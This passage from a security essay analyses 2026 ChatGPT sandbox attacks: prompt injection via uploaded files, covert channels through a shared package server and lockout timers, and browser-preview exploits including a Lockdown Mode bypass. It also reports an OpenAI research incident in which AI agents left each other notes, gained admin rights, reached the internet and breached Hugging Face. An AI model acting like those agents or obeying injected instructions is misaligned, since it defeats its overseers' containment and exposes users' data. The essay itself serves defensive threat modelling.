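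The abstract does not include a figure for how often ChatGPT followed the injected text. This is a large gap because only this step depends on how the model responds. Root access and an altered process work the same way, or nearly so, each time. A model might comply 90% of the time or 2%, and a new version could change the rate. Even a low rate would be dangerous, though, because an attacker who keeps control of the container can try again within the same conversation.

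### Reaching the user's data and getting it out

The permission to read the user's email or cloud storage is outside the container, so the attacker needs the model to use it. An attacker who controls what the model reads may be able to direct its email and storage tools without having a password.

The abstract lists "privilege confusion" among the attack's ingredients. Security engineers use a similar term, "confused deputy", for a program that uses its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The connected service receives a valid request from an assistant the user has authorised, so it has no basis for rejecting it.

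Brauchler had pointed out in 2025 that a language model reads data from sources with different levels of trust at the same time, and asked how developers should decide how much to trust the model. A cautious answer is to trust it no more than the least trusted data it has read. After ChatGPT opened a stranger's spreadsheet, developers would then treat its next request for the user's email as if the stranger might have made it.

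A provider could ask the user to approve such requests, but the question has to be specific to be useful. Users are likely to approve "Allow ChatGPT to continue?" without thinking. A question like "Search your email for the Henderson contract?" might surprise someone who had asked about kettles. The question should also be rare, or people will approve it out of habit, as Claude Code's users seem to have done.

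The data then had to leave a container with no direct internet access. Other ChatGPT features can communicate with the outside. In January 2026, Willison found one, a download tool that could fetch files from selected public addresses (*What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, 2026). OpenAI had put safeguards on these features. Check Point Research describes one meant to stop web search from sending sensitive chat content out in a query.

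Kosman's attack used ChatGPT's Task Scheduler, which runs tasks later, to get data out. The filter meant to block malicious web addresses failed. The attack then used lockout timers on a shared package server to pass data and commands between the isolated container and an attacker outside it.

The mistake was to treat the container's isolation as if it isolated the whole product. Piltch's test of ChatGPT's browsing tool exposed the same problem in 2023. ChatGPT has since gained many more features, and each one that can load a URL is a possible way out of the sandbox.

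The control is to send all outbound requests through one gateway, whichever feature makes them. The gateway needs each request's destination, the conversation that led to it, and whether that conversation had opened an outside file. OpenAI already uses a proxy of this general kind for its developers' containers. Extending it to a whole product would be harder, because separate teams build the features and each has legitimate reasons to contact the internet. A strict gateway would break some features at first.

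If Aviatrix is right about the opening step, the app can also guard against it simply by displaying any prompt that arrives through a link and waiting for the user to send it. An attacker could still email the spreadsheet to a user who then uploads it, which is probably the more natural way to deliver it.

### Why the host didn't matter

Kosman's attacker could stay inside the container and use the services around it, whereas ChatMate had to reach the host, as Lahav showed. No step in the abstract involves the host, so neither patching it nor separating it from the container with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine with its own kernel, would have made a difference to Kosman's attack.

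In its 2024 rules, OpenAI asked researchers for proof that they had left the sandbox. Kosman's attacker never left it in that sense, and so could have taken a user's data without being able to supply that proof. The attack fits OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty better, though the abstract gives no success rate to show that it would qualify.

The host boundary still limited the damage. The talk's abstract promises "Cross-tenant data exfiltration", meaning that data crosses from one customer's environment to another's. The published steps let an attacker in one account receive data from the container of a victim who has opened the malicious file, but they include no way to enter the container of a customer who hasn't. The talk's title mentions a billion users, which is at most the number of people an attacker could try to trick.

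This is still serious because the attacker reaches both the outside network and the user's data, which amounts to escaping the sandbox by two routes.

### What patching one step would leave in place

A spreadsheet that gives root access is an ordinary flaw, and OpenAI should be able to patch it. Security Arsenal argues that there is "no patch to deploy" because attacks like this one combine features that work as intended. That argument is much stronger for the later steps, since the interpreter is meant to return output, the model is meant to read it, and the connected services are meant to answer the model.

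If OpenAI fixed only the spreadsheet parser, an attacker could still try many other ways to run code in the container, including other file formats, pickle files and instructions that persuade the model to write the code. The product is meant to run code there, so OpenAI can't remove every way to do it.

Removing root access would help more. It would make tampering harder to hide and easier to undo, and it would protect programs that only root can change. It might not protect the interpreter process. The model's code runs inside that process and shares its memory, so hostile code may be able to interfere with later results even without root. A provider can reduce this risk by running each piece of code in a new process and keeping the program that reports the results out of the code's reach. The user's tables would then have to be saved and reloaded between steps, which is slow for large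 files. Hostile code could still print false results.

If OpenAI stopped attackers from getting data out through scheduled tasks, they would look for another way. OpenAI closed the DNS channel in February 2026, and Kosman's chain later got data out in other ways. Each such fix is still worth making because it makes an attack harder and a less skilled attacker may give up, but the number of ways to get data out tends to grow as the product does.

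Security Arsenal first recommends that companies that run agents themselves let the sandbox contact only approved destinations. This would stop many simpler attacks. But its sample list includes public package sites, and Kosman's last step ran through a package server that the container was allowed to use, so approved destinations also need limits on what code can do there.

Its advice to authorise each tool call separately and log it in full addresses the weakness more directly. The log has to be kept outside the container, where an attacker with root access to the container can't change it. An investigator could then see that a question about kettles had led to a search of the user's email, even if every result from the container looked normal.

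Restricting what the model can do once it has read an outside file would help most, and would also have limited ChatMate. An attacker who controlled the interpreter could still falsify the sales figures, but would find it much harder to use that control to copy the user's mailbox.

When a task needs both the user's emails and a supplier's spreadsheet, a provider could fetch the emails, close the outside connections, and then open the spreadsheet. Code in the spreadsheet might be able to read those emails, but it couldn't retrieve any others.

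## July to September 2026: a shared package server connects separate sandboxes

ChatGPT ran each user's code in a separate container, and OpenAI's network rules stopped those containers from contacting each other. But they all fetched software libraries from the same internal server. In September 2026 Check Point Research showed that code in one user's container could leave messages there for code in another's. Simcha Kosman had presented a slower way of doing this at Black Hat a month earlier. In a separate OpenAI system for training and testing models, AI agents had been leaving each other notes on a similar server since May.

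### Why isolated containers need a shared server

A program that analyses sales figures usually relies on other people's libraries, for example to read workbooks or draw charts, and those libraries rely on others. A provider can build the popular ones into the container but can't predict everything a user will need. Public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) offer the rest, but if code in the container could access the internet to download libraries, it could also send data out.

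A package server avoids this. When a container requests a library, the server downloads it from the public registry, keeps a copy, and sends that copy to any container that later requests the same library.

A server shared by all the containers downloads each library only once, keeps working when a public registry is down, and lets the provider block a malicious library in one place. But it can communicate with every container and with the internet, which the containers are not supposed to reach. If the server accepts the wrong kind of request, it can undo the separation between customers, the block on outside traffic, or both.

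### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied leaks like this for more than 50 years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the program from calling any other program, which Lampson thought impractical because useful programs depend on others. If the program calls another, the customer has to either trust that one or confine it too. A provider whose containers need a package server faces much the same choice.

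Lampson pointed out that a confined program can leak data without sending anything that looks like a message. It can alternate between heavy computation and idling in a pattern, which another program can detect from changes in its own speed. It can also use file locks, because many systems block one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program repeatedly opens a file for reading and closes it in a pattern, while a second program regularly tries to write to the file. Each blocked write stands for a one and each successful write for a zero, although the confined program only reads the file.

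These are covert channels, ways of passing information through a mechanism that nobody built to carry it. Later writers divided them into storage channels and timing channels. A storage channel leaves a mark that the receiver can read afterwards, while a timing channel signals through delay or availability, so the receiver has to check at the right moment. The two kinds can overlap, because a system that makes someone wait usually has to store the reason somewhere.

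### Package metadata as a shared clipboard

*The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which Check Point Research published on 8 September 2026, describes a storage channel between ChatGPT accounts. Its author, Alexey Bukhteyev, found the channel in Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Artifactory can store metadata, called properties, alongside each library. A software team might use properties to record which libraries it has tested.

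ChatGPT's containers held a credential for downloading libraries. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) reports that the credential also let them set and read properties on libraries the server had already stored. Code in one account's container could therefore attach text to a library, and code in another account's container could read it. The text could include whole files in Base64, a standard way of writing any data as ordinary characters. In TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers say that the text was readable "moments later" and that they split large data into pieces and reassembled it in the other container.

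OpenAI seems to have assumed that a credential issued for reading could only read. Artifactory administrators can grant read, write and admin permissions separately, according to GitGuardian, so a narrower credential was possible. But the mistake is easy to make because the server saves a copy of a library when a container first requests it, and the account making the request may need permission to save that copy.

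To steal data through the channel, the attacker first had to get malicious instructions into the victim's chat. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do that. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained the instructions, or use a custom GPT whose builder had hidden them in its configuration.

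The instructions were for ChatGPT to check the package server for a command, so the attacker could decide later what to steal. In the demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail and asked ChatGPT an unrelated question. ChatGPT answered normally, but in the same turn it also fetched the attacker's command, retrieved email data from the victim's account, and left the result on the server. The attacker collected it from a different ChatGPT account.

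The only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" notice, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. If ChatGPT had asked for approval before reading it, the victim would have had a chance to refuse. eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected service performs an action, but this protects only people who have turned it on.

Watching for suspicious internet addresses wouldn't have caught the theft, because the shared clipboard kept the data within OpenAI's own systems and the attacker read it in an ordinary chat. In ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a Gmail inbox to the attacker's server, whose address a provider could at least look for. The DNS channel that Check Point Research described in March 2026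 also led to an outside server.

This attack crossed the boundary between accounts, which Lahav had tried and failed to do in Copilot. The victim's own session had to follow the planted instructions first, so an attacker could not enter any container they chose. Check Point Research calls an assistant that follows such instructions a "coerced insider". The damage depends on what the assistant can already access, which might include email, Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub and earlier chats.

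The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point Research published its findings, and OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the server. TechRadar mistakenly wrote "commissioned". The shutdown may explain why ordinary ChatGPT chats could no longer install packages by the end of August, but that is a guess based on the dates.

A provider that wants to keep package installation can give containers a read-only credential. It can also filter requests to the server, accepting only those for a named library and version. Even with both measures, one container can leave traces that another can detect. If a container requests an obscure library, the server saves a copy, and the next container to request it gets a faster reply. An attacker could use that difference to send one bit per library. Giving each account its own cache would prevent this, but it would use more storage and slow installation.

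### Lockout timers as a signal

Kosman's channel at Black Hat did not require write permission. Many servers temporarily refuse logins after several failed attempts, to slow down password guessing. AppSec Day Israel describes the lockouts on ChatGPT's package server as "globally visible", meaning that a lockout triggered from one container also affected others.

This works much like Lampson's file lock. In each agreed interval, the sender either causes a lockout or doesn't, and the receiver checks whether the server is refusing logins. A refusal means one and a normal response means zero. According to the abstract, the channel is half-duplex, so data can travel in either direction but only one way at a time. An attacker can therefore send a command and then receive the result.

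The failed assumption was that a lockout affects only the person who caused it. A read-only credential would have closed Check Point's channel but not this one, because the sender only has to fail to log in.

The provider could count failed logins separately for each container. An attacker with many containers would get more guesses, but guessing a long, random password is impractical. A better option is to keep the credential out of the container and have a proxy add it to each request, as OpenAI already does for keys in its developers' containers. If the proxy also removes any login details the container supplies, code inside the container cannot cause a failed login.

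### How much each channel can carry

The abstract doesn't give the length of a lockout or the speed of the channel, so these figures only illustrate the scale. If a lockout lasts 60 seconds and carries one yes-or-no signal (one bit), sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 256 minutes, or 4 hours 16 minutes.

Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a one-megabyte spreadsheet becomes about 1.33 million characters. If one Artifactory property holds 2,000 characters, the spreadsheet needs 667 properties.

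| Stolen data | Size in bytes | Properties to write | Time by lockout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An encryption key | 32 | 1 | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| A patient's name and a short assessment | 500 | 1 | 2 days 19 hours |
| A spreadsheet | 1,000,000 | 667 | 15 years |

Sending the spreadsheet through the metadata would take about 11 minutes at one write per second. The lockout channel is too slow for whole files, and sending even the key through it would take most of a several-hour ChatGPT session.

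The sender could exceed one bit a minute if the server kept a separate lockout for each username. Using 64 usernames at once would cut the time for the key to four minutes. Errors would lower the rate; for example, someone else's failed login might turn a zero into a one. If each signal has a probability *p* of arriving wrong in either direction, it can carry at most 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. With one signal in 20 wrong, the limit is 0.71 bits per signal, and the key takes at least six hours at one signal a minute.

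The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, treated covert channels slower than one bit a second as acceptable in most settings. The lockout channel in this example is 60 times slower, at one bit a minute. But the threshold is less reassuring for a chatbot with access to email. An attacker can have the model read the mailbox and answer a question such as "Has the company accepted the offer?", which takes only one bit. Commands can also be short, since eight bits can select one of 256 commands the attacker prepared earlier.

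The lockout channel is easy to notice. About half the bits of a random key are ones, so sending it causes around 128 lockouts. Containers that hold the correct credential should rarely fail to log in, so a provider could reasonably investigate after two or three lockouts. The metadata channel is harder to detect by counting, because a single write can steal the key or the patient's assessment.

### AI agents' notes on OpenAI's research server

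OpenAI also ran Artifactory in its internal research environment, where it trains and tests models, not in the consumer chatbot. In its technical report on the incident that followed, OpenAI states that the activity did not affect customer data and that the models ran without the safeguards it applies in its products. The case still shows what code can do through a shared package server, whether a person or a model wrote it.

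On 8 May 2026 an agent (a model working through a task with tools) had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which its container couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it couldn't reach, and it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May other agents began finding such notes, and over time added their own.

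These first notes came from training runs, although news coverage has mostly described the agents as taking part in evaluations. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for installing libraries, and that credential also allowed them to write files, so the agents could post notes without exploiting a flaw in Artifactory. Infosecurity Magazine's article *OpenAI* gives totals of 1,206 agents and more than 70,000 messages.

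By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the server, partly using information from the notes. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

A month later, on 26 June, the agents took over the server during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. They used another flaw to give their shared credential administrator rights. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning when it found that "reader is ADMIN". The account's name suggests that it was meant to have only read access.

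A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the takeover in early July, which some reports give as the date of the takeover itself.

OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, and blocked the vulnerable functions. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents were communicating through Artifactory again, this time by writing messages in folder names. According to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, these folders were in the part of the server that stores copies of files from outside.

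A provider can't close this kind of channel by removing one feature. Any name that one container can choose and another can list can hold a message, as the folder names did. OpenAI had restricted the requests that agents could make, but the remaining ones still allowed this. The agents had also had practice, because OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when the earlier message board was running.

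Agents also regained access to the internet on 8 July. On 9 July one of them gained root on the virtual machine beneath its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound controls on its research machines blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory, the package server, which had its own internet connection. In ChatMate, the escape had been valuable because the host itself was connected to the internet.

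Over the following days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material for their tests. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from its research containers.

An ordinary attacker on ChatGPT would have fewer resources. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the full chain of events took three million GPU hours, and OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and for working with other agents. The incident is therefore poor evidence that a consumer chatbot would do the same unprompted. But writing the first notes required only a shared credential with write access, much like the one Check Point Research found in ChatGPT's containers.

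Check Point Research says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that both cases originated in the same shared internal service, according to medianet's German-language article *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026). OpenAI describes the agents' server as part of its research environment.

Both accounts can be true if Check Point Research means the same product with a similar configuration. If it means a single server, the agents' administrator rights would have extended to the libraries that ChatGPT installed for customers. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the activity had no effect on its products. OpenAI knows which servers it ran, so its account is probably more reliable on this point.

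### How many flaws, and which versions fix them

Reports differ on whether the incident exposed eight or nine flaws in Artifactory, and both numbers have a basis. JFrog fixed nine flaws in the releases of 27 July and, according to noze, credited eight of them to OpenAI. Willison counted eight credited to OpenAI in the release notes for version 7.161.15, while *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (Paganini, 2026) gives nine.

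JFrog's table of advisories shows that it published 13 flaws that day, including the nine already counted and four that affected only older versions. One of those four, CVE-2026-65616, matches the flaw that the agents used to become administrators on 26 June. The flaw that let agents replace a trusted container image in the server's store appeared only in August.

| Published in 2026 | Flaws | Newest versions with the fixes |
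|---|---:|---|
| 27 July | 13 | 7.161.15 and 7.146.34 |
| 12 August | 25 | 7.161.16 and 7.146.35 |
| 25 August | 4 | 7.161.19 and 7.146.36 |
| 28 August | 1 | 7.161.20 and 7.146.38 |

That makes 43 flaws in about a month. The agents did not use all of them, and many are minor. The rise is probably due more to closer examination of Artifactory than to a sudden decline in its quality. OpenAI's staff were among those looking, since Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-68753* (2026) credits an OpenAI employee with finding one of the 12 August flaws. JFrog updated its cloud service, but companies that run their own copy, as OpenAI did, have to install the new version.

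Artifactory's anonymous access option lets people use parts of the server without logging in, which affects who can exploit some of these flaws. At least five of the nine July flaws require some kind of user account or permission, so turning the option off should prevent many outsiders from exploiting them. In 2024, JFrog warned that attackers could also exploit an earlier flaw on servers with anonymous access enabled.

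Turning off anonymous access isn't enough, though. Even with it off, one of the August flaws could give an unauthenticated caller an anonymous user's token. The flaw of 28 August, which JFrog rates critical, could make such a caller an administrator under the default configuration. The setting also matters less to a chatbot provider, because hostile code can use the valid credential already in the provider's containers.

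JFrog argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. OpenAI's timeline weakens this argument. By 6 July, OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about, but on 8 July agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Fast repairs are still necessary, but a server that untrusted code can reach also needs limits that work even when the server has undiscovered flaws.

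A provider could get most of the benefit of a package server from a read-only copy. A separate machine would download approved libraries once a day, and the server that containers use would have no internet connection, no login and nothing a container can change. Attackers could not write in properties or folder names, trigger lockouts, or reach the internet through the server. Users would wait up to a day for new releases and would lack libraries the provider hadn't copied. Containers could still signal to each other by making the server busy, as Lampson described, unless the provider limited how many requests each could make.

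## September to November 2026: code previews in the browser and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT also runs code on its users' own computers, where OpenAI's network controls for containers don't apply. Since February 2026 it has been able to turn a block of HTML into a small working web page inside the chat, called an HTML preview. The page can contain JavaScript, which runs in the user's browser, so a user who asks about sales figures might get an interactive chart.

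The user's browser draws that chart, and a browser can contact almost any site on the internet, so data can leak even if the container that read the spreadsheet has no internet access. Hidden instructions in the spreadsheet could have the model write the figures into a preview, along with code to send them to an attacker. Rehberger's 2023 image trick also sent data through the user's browser, but an image makes a single request, whereas a preview is a whole program. The preview needs its own sandbox, which the browser has to enforce.

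### How a browser confines a preview

Websites have long shown other people's content, such as videos and adverts, in frames, which are web pages displayed inside another page. The browser keeps pages from different web addresses apart, so code in an advert can't read the page around it. On chatgpt.com this separation protects the user's account, because any code that runs as part of the main page can send requests to OpenAI's servers as the signed-in user.

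ChatGPT shows previews in a sandboxed frame at a separate address. The browser blocks such a frame from doing some things an ordinary page can do, such as opening new windows, unless the site that created the frame allows them.

Browsers let frames exchange messages so that, for example, a frame containing a chart can send the main page the amount of space the chart requires. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, compares this to a mail slot. Code in the preview can't enter the main page, but it can send messages to it. This is safe only if the main page checks who sent each message before acting on it.

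The content security policy is a further safeguard. Through it, the site gives the browser a list of the places a page's scripts may come from. If an attacker inserts something into the page, the browser should still refuse to run a script from anywhere else.

### Parameter's account takeover

In October 2026, Goyal and colleagues at the security firm Parameter built a ChatGPT conversation that attacked anyone who opened a link to it while signed in. The conversation contained a graph and a preview, each harmless on its own.

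To draw the graph, ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library called MathLive into its main page. MathLive includes an on-screen keyboard, and it accepted messages containing a new keyboard layout from any frame, including the preview. The library needed to check the sender because ChatGPT's previews run code that a stranger may have influenced. On many websites the missing check might never matter, because nothing hostile is running in a neighbouring frame.

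The layout could also contain HTML, which MathLive inserted into the main page without removing dangerous code. A keyboard needs little more than a list of keys and labels, so accepting only plain text would have prevented this even without a check on the sender.

The researchers used the HTML to create a new frame. Because the main page had created it, the browser treated the frame as part of chatgpt.com, and the frame had no sandbox restrictions. The original preview stayed confined throughout.

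The last obstacle, the content security policy, blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed scripts from YouTube. The researchers found a way to make YouTube return a script they chose. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with its list of approved addresses for Claude's container.

Removing YouTube from the list of approved sites would have stopped this version of the attack. But as The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) points out, a preview could still have pushed HTML into the main page, and another researcher might have found a different approved site to use.

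The script listed the victim's recent conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to the researchers' server. The most reliable version required the victim to open the link and click the Preview button once. In a later version the preview opened by itself, and the researchers reproduced this three times in a separate account. An early version was much less convincing because the victim first had to connect an app that the researchers controlled.

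Parameter says the script could do anything the victim could do on chatgpt.com. The demonstration showed the script only reading and sending conversations, but the wider claim is reasonable because the script had the same access as the site. It could presumably also have asked ChatGPT to search the victim's connected email. An attacker in one account could therefore reach data in another without using a container, so stronger isolation on OpenAI's servers would not have prevented the attack.

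Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised the flaw's rating to P1 (the most serious category), and by 26 October had changed ChatGPT's website to reject the messages. The Hacker News found no report in Parameter's account of the attack being used in the real world.

OpenAI paid a bounty of $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considered "a bit cheap". That looks low for a top-category flaw that gave access to a whole account after one or two clicks. Microsoft had paid Lahav $48,000 for the escape from Copilot's container to its host, although bounties also depend on how each company runs its programme.

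### What Lockdown Mode restricts

By then OpenAI had Lockdown Mode, a setting intended to make it much harder to steal data from a conversation. OpenAI announced it for enterprise, education and healthcare plans on 13 February in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), and extended it to personal and smaller business accounts from 4 June. The company designed it for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most people don't need it.

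Lockdown Mode accepts that a model will sometimes follow hidden instructions and tries to stop the resulting theft at its last step, when data leaves. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what changes:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web |
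| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Canvas, a panel for editing text and code | Users can't let its code access the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse |
| Connected services, personal accounts | ChatGPT blocks live access and changes that conflict with the mode |
| Connected services, managed workspaces | Administrators choose what to allow |

Stored pages help because a request for one stays inside OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server never receives any data hidden in the address.

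OpenAI describes these limits as deterministic, meaning ordinary software enforces them regardless of what the model outputs. Turning off network access for Canvas also removes an approval request that a user might accept out of habit.

Under these restrictions, search results may be out of date or missing, and users have to turn the mode off to get a long research report. OpenAI lets them do that for a single chat.

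### The popup that bypassed it

Brinsa (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that Lockdown Mode's list doesn't mention HTML previews. ChatGPT gained these previews the same month OpenAI announced the mode. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research, who also found the shared clipboard on ChatGPT's package server, discovered that a preview could send data out with Lockdown Mode on.

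OpenAI had tried to prevent this by running each preview inside two sandboxed frames, one within the other, and asking the user before the preview could contact an outside site. But it let the frames open popup windows that ran outside the sandbox. To control these windows, OpenAI replaced the preview's command for opening them with a version that asked for approval.

The replacement command ran inside the preview, alongside the attacker's code. It worked only if that code used the command OpenAI had given it, and Bukhteyev found that the code could obtain an unmodified copy and open a window without asking. A check that hostile code can reach is weak for the same reason that monitoring inside a container is weak against an attacker with root. The browser could have blocked the window if OpenAI had not configured it to allow popups.

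The attack was most serious in ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app built with Electron, which packages web pages as desktop programs. The popup opened without a click in that app, and Check Point built a malicious custom GPT that sent the conversation to an outside server while the victim was chatting with it. Brinsa explains that the attack needed a click in the preview in ordinary browsers, because they usually stop a page from opening windows unprompted.

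*Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) describes other uses of the same flaw. The popup kept ChatGPT's icon and showed whatever title the attacker chose, so it could pass for an update and offer malware. In the desktop app, the victim had to click to download the file, but a browser might download it automatically, even for someone without a ChatGPT account who opened a shared chat. Check Point could also sign the user out of the app and show a fake login page.

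These attacks work on people who would be suspicious of the same message in an email. The window appears while they are using ChatGPT and looks like part of it.

OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed both popup permissions from the outer frame. Check Point retested the bypass and found that it no longer worked, then published its report on 5 November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its own servers. According to Duggan, Check Point's report describes no real attacks and doesn't specify how long the gap existed.

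Check Point told The Hacker News that its flaw and Parameter's were different weaknesses in the same component (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026).

| | Check Point's bypass | Parameter's takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code ended up | A window outside the preview's sandbox | The main chatgpt.com page |
| What it could reach | The conversation, including uploaded files | Anything in the account on chatgpt.com |
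| What the user had to do | Click in the preview, or just chat in the desktop app | Open a link, and in one version click Preview |
| What OpenAI changed | The frame's permissions | Which messages the main page accepts |
| Date of the fix | 18 September | 26 October |

According to some headlines, Check Point gained access to a victim's "entire chat history", which probably means the whole current conversation. The popup didn't run as chatgpt.com, so it couldn't directly open older chats, and the malicious GPT had to supply the text. That conversation might still contain the document that had led someone to turn on Lockdown Mode.

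### Restrictions on tools and restrictions on the app

Lockdown Mode mostly restricts what ChatGPT can do with its tools. But the model can put a secret in a preview without a network tool, by writing a page that contains it. The app then runs that page on a computer with an internet connection, and the software controlling the model's tools detects no data leaving.

OpenAI had recognised part of this danger, since it turned off network access for code in Canvas. Willison thinks HTML previews are the latest version of the idea behind Canvas. If so, OpenAI had restricted one feature by name and then offered much the same ability through another. A list of restricted features needs updating whenever the product changes, and the team that adds a feature may not maintain the list.

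Lockdown Mode would be safer if nothing the model writes could contact the network when the app displays it. The simplest way to enforce this is to show the code as text and never run it, but that would frustrate someone who wanted to explore a chart. A provider could instead run the page in a frame that the browser keeps offline, without permission to open windows. A chart that carries its own data would still work, though a map that loads its images from another site would not.

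An offline frame wouldn't have prevented Parameter's attack, because the preview only had to send a message to the main page. The main page has to treat everything from a preview as hostile, much as OpenAI's servers have to treat replies from a container. This is harder to maintain, since any library that OpenAI adds to the page can add a message listener. An automated test could load each feature and report every listener that accepts messages from a preview.

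Lockdown Mode probably wouldn't have helped against that attack either. The script acted as the signed-in user, and users of personal accounts can turn the mode off, so the script presumably could have too.

### What Lockdown Mode still achieves

Lockdown Mode is still useful despite the two flaws. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed it in June, and the reasons to welcome it still hold after the bypass. It blocks attacks like Piltch's by limiting browsing to stored copies, and attacks like ShadowLeak by turning Deep Research off. An attacker now has to find a flaw in the app or in OpenAI's systems, which is much harder than hiding a sentence in a web page.

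Lockdown Mode doesn't cover every service that code in a container can reach. OpenAI separately closed the DNS path and shut down the shared package server. On a personal account, though, blocking live access to Gmail would probably have kept the victim's mail out of the package-server attack, even with the server running.

Companies with managed workspaces have more to do, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable their connected services. OpenAI advises administrators not to let ChatGPT write to a service unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. For example, ChatGPT might copy confidential figures into a shared document that an outside supplier can open. Limits on browsing wouldn't prevent this, because it involves no suspicious web request.

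OpenAI also says that Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". It names unforeseen combinations of features as one remaining risk, and the combination of a graph and a preview fits that description. Duggan recommends that organisations record the setting as a reduction in risk, which seems right. Someone reviewing a confidential contract should turn it on, but should still avoid unfamiliar custom GPTs and be wary of a window that asks for a password.

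Lockdown Mode also does not protect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. A malicious spreadsheet can still make ChatGPT wrongly attribute a problem to toasters instead of kettles, and the user may act on that answer even if no data leaves the chat.

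## How providers draw the security boundary at the end of 2026

Lockdown Mode restricts a list of features that didn't include HTML previews. A provider can find such gaps more reliably by assuming that the code in the container is hostile and has root, then listing every component outside the container that accepts input from that code, directly or indirectly.

For a chatbot, the list usually includes services on the host, the name resolver, the package server, and any proxy that adds credentials to requests. It should also include the model, which reads the code's output; the user's connected accounts, which the model can search; and the display, which may run whatever the model writes.

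A provider has reason to assume that an attacker has root in the container, even though most code there only adds up a column or draws a chart, because it can't tell which upload will be the exception. The assumption also saves its engineers from having to prove that an attacker could never get root. The security engineer Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that browser makers have worked this way for years. They expect the sandbox to fail eventually and limit what an attacker gains when it does. Horatau blames the OpenAI incident on the lack of such a design, since isolated agents could all reach one shared component with network access.

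For each path, the provider writes down the asset at risk, the assumption that protects it, a control that would still hold if the assumption were wrong, and a test that would show the control failing. For AWS's Sandbox mode, a single lookup of a public domain name would have been enough to show the failure.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* classifies theft, deleted files and runaway spending as forms of escape. The last two need their own limits.

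### A chatbot that reads spreadsheets and email

Suppose a buyer uploads a supplier's price list and asks a chatbot to compare it with the prices the supplier promised by email. The chatbot runs code in a container, installs libraries from a package server, and can search the buyer's mailbox but not send mail. The price list contains malicious code that has already gained root.

| Path | Asset at risk | Assumption | Control | Test that would show a failure |
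|---|---|---|---|---|
| File parser | The buyer's other uploads | Opening a file is safer than running a program | Parse each file in its own empty container | As root in the parser's container, look for a marked file from another upload |
| Host services | The host and its credentials | Only trusted programs can call them | A separate network, and a login for every service | Try to contact each host service from the container |
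| Name resolver | Anything in the container | A lookup carries no data | Answer only for listed internal names | Look up a new name under a domain the provider owns, and see whether the query arrives |
| Package server | Other customers' data | Containers can only download | A read-only copy for each account, with no login | Try to leave a trace from one test account that another can detect |
| Credentials | The services they unlock | Code won't find or misuse them | Keep them in an outside proxy that allows only this task's requests | Search the container for a marked key, then ask the proxy for something unrelated |
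| Output the model reads | The buyer's mailbox | The output is what the code produced | Software outside the model checks each new email search | Replace the output with a request for an unrelated email |
| Connected mailbox | All the buyer's email | The model searches only for what the buyer wants | Access to this supplier's messages only | Use the chatbot's access to open someone else's message |
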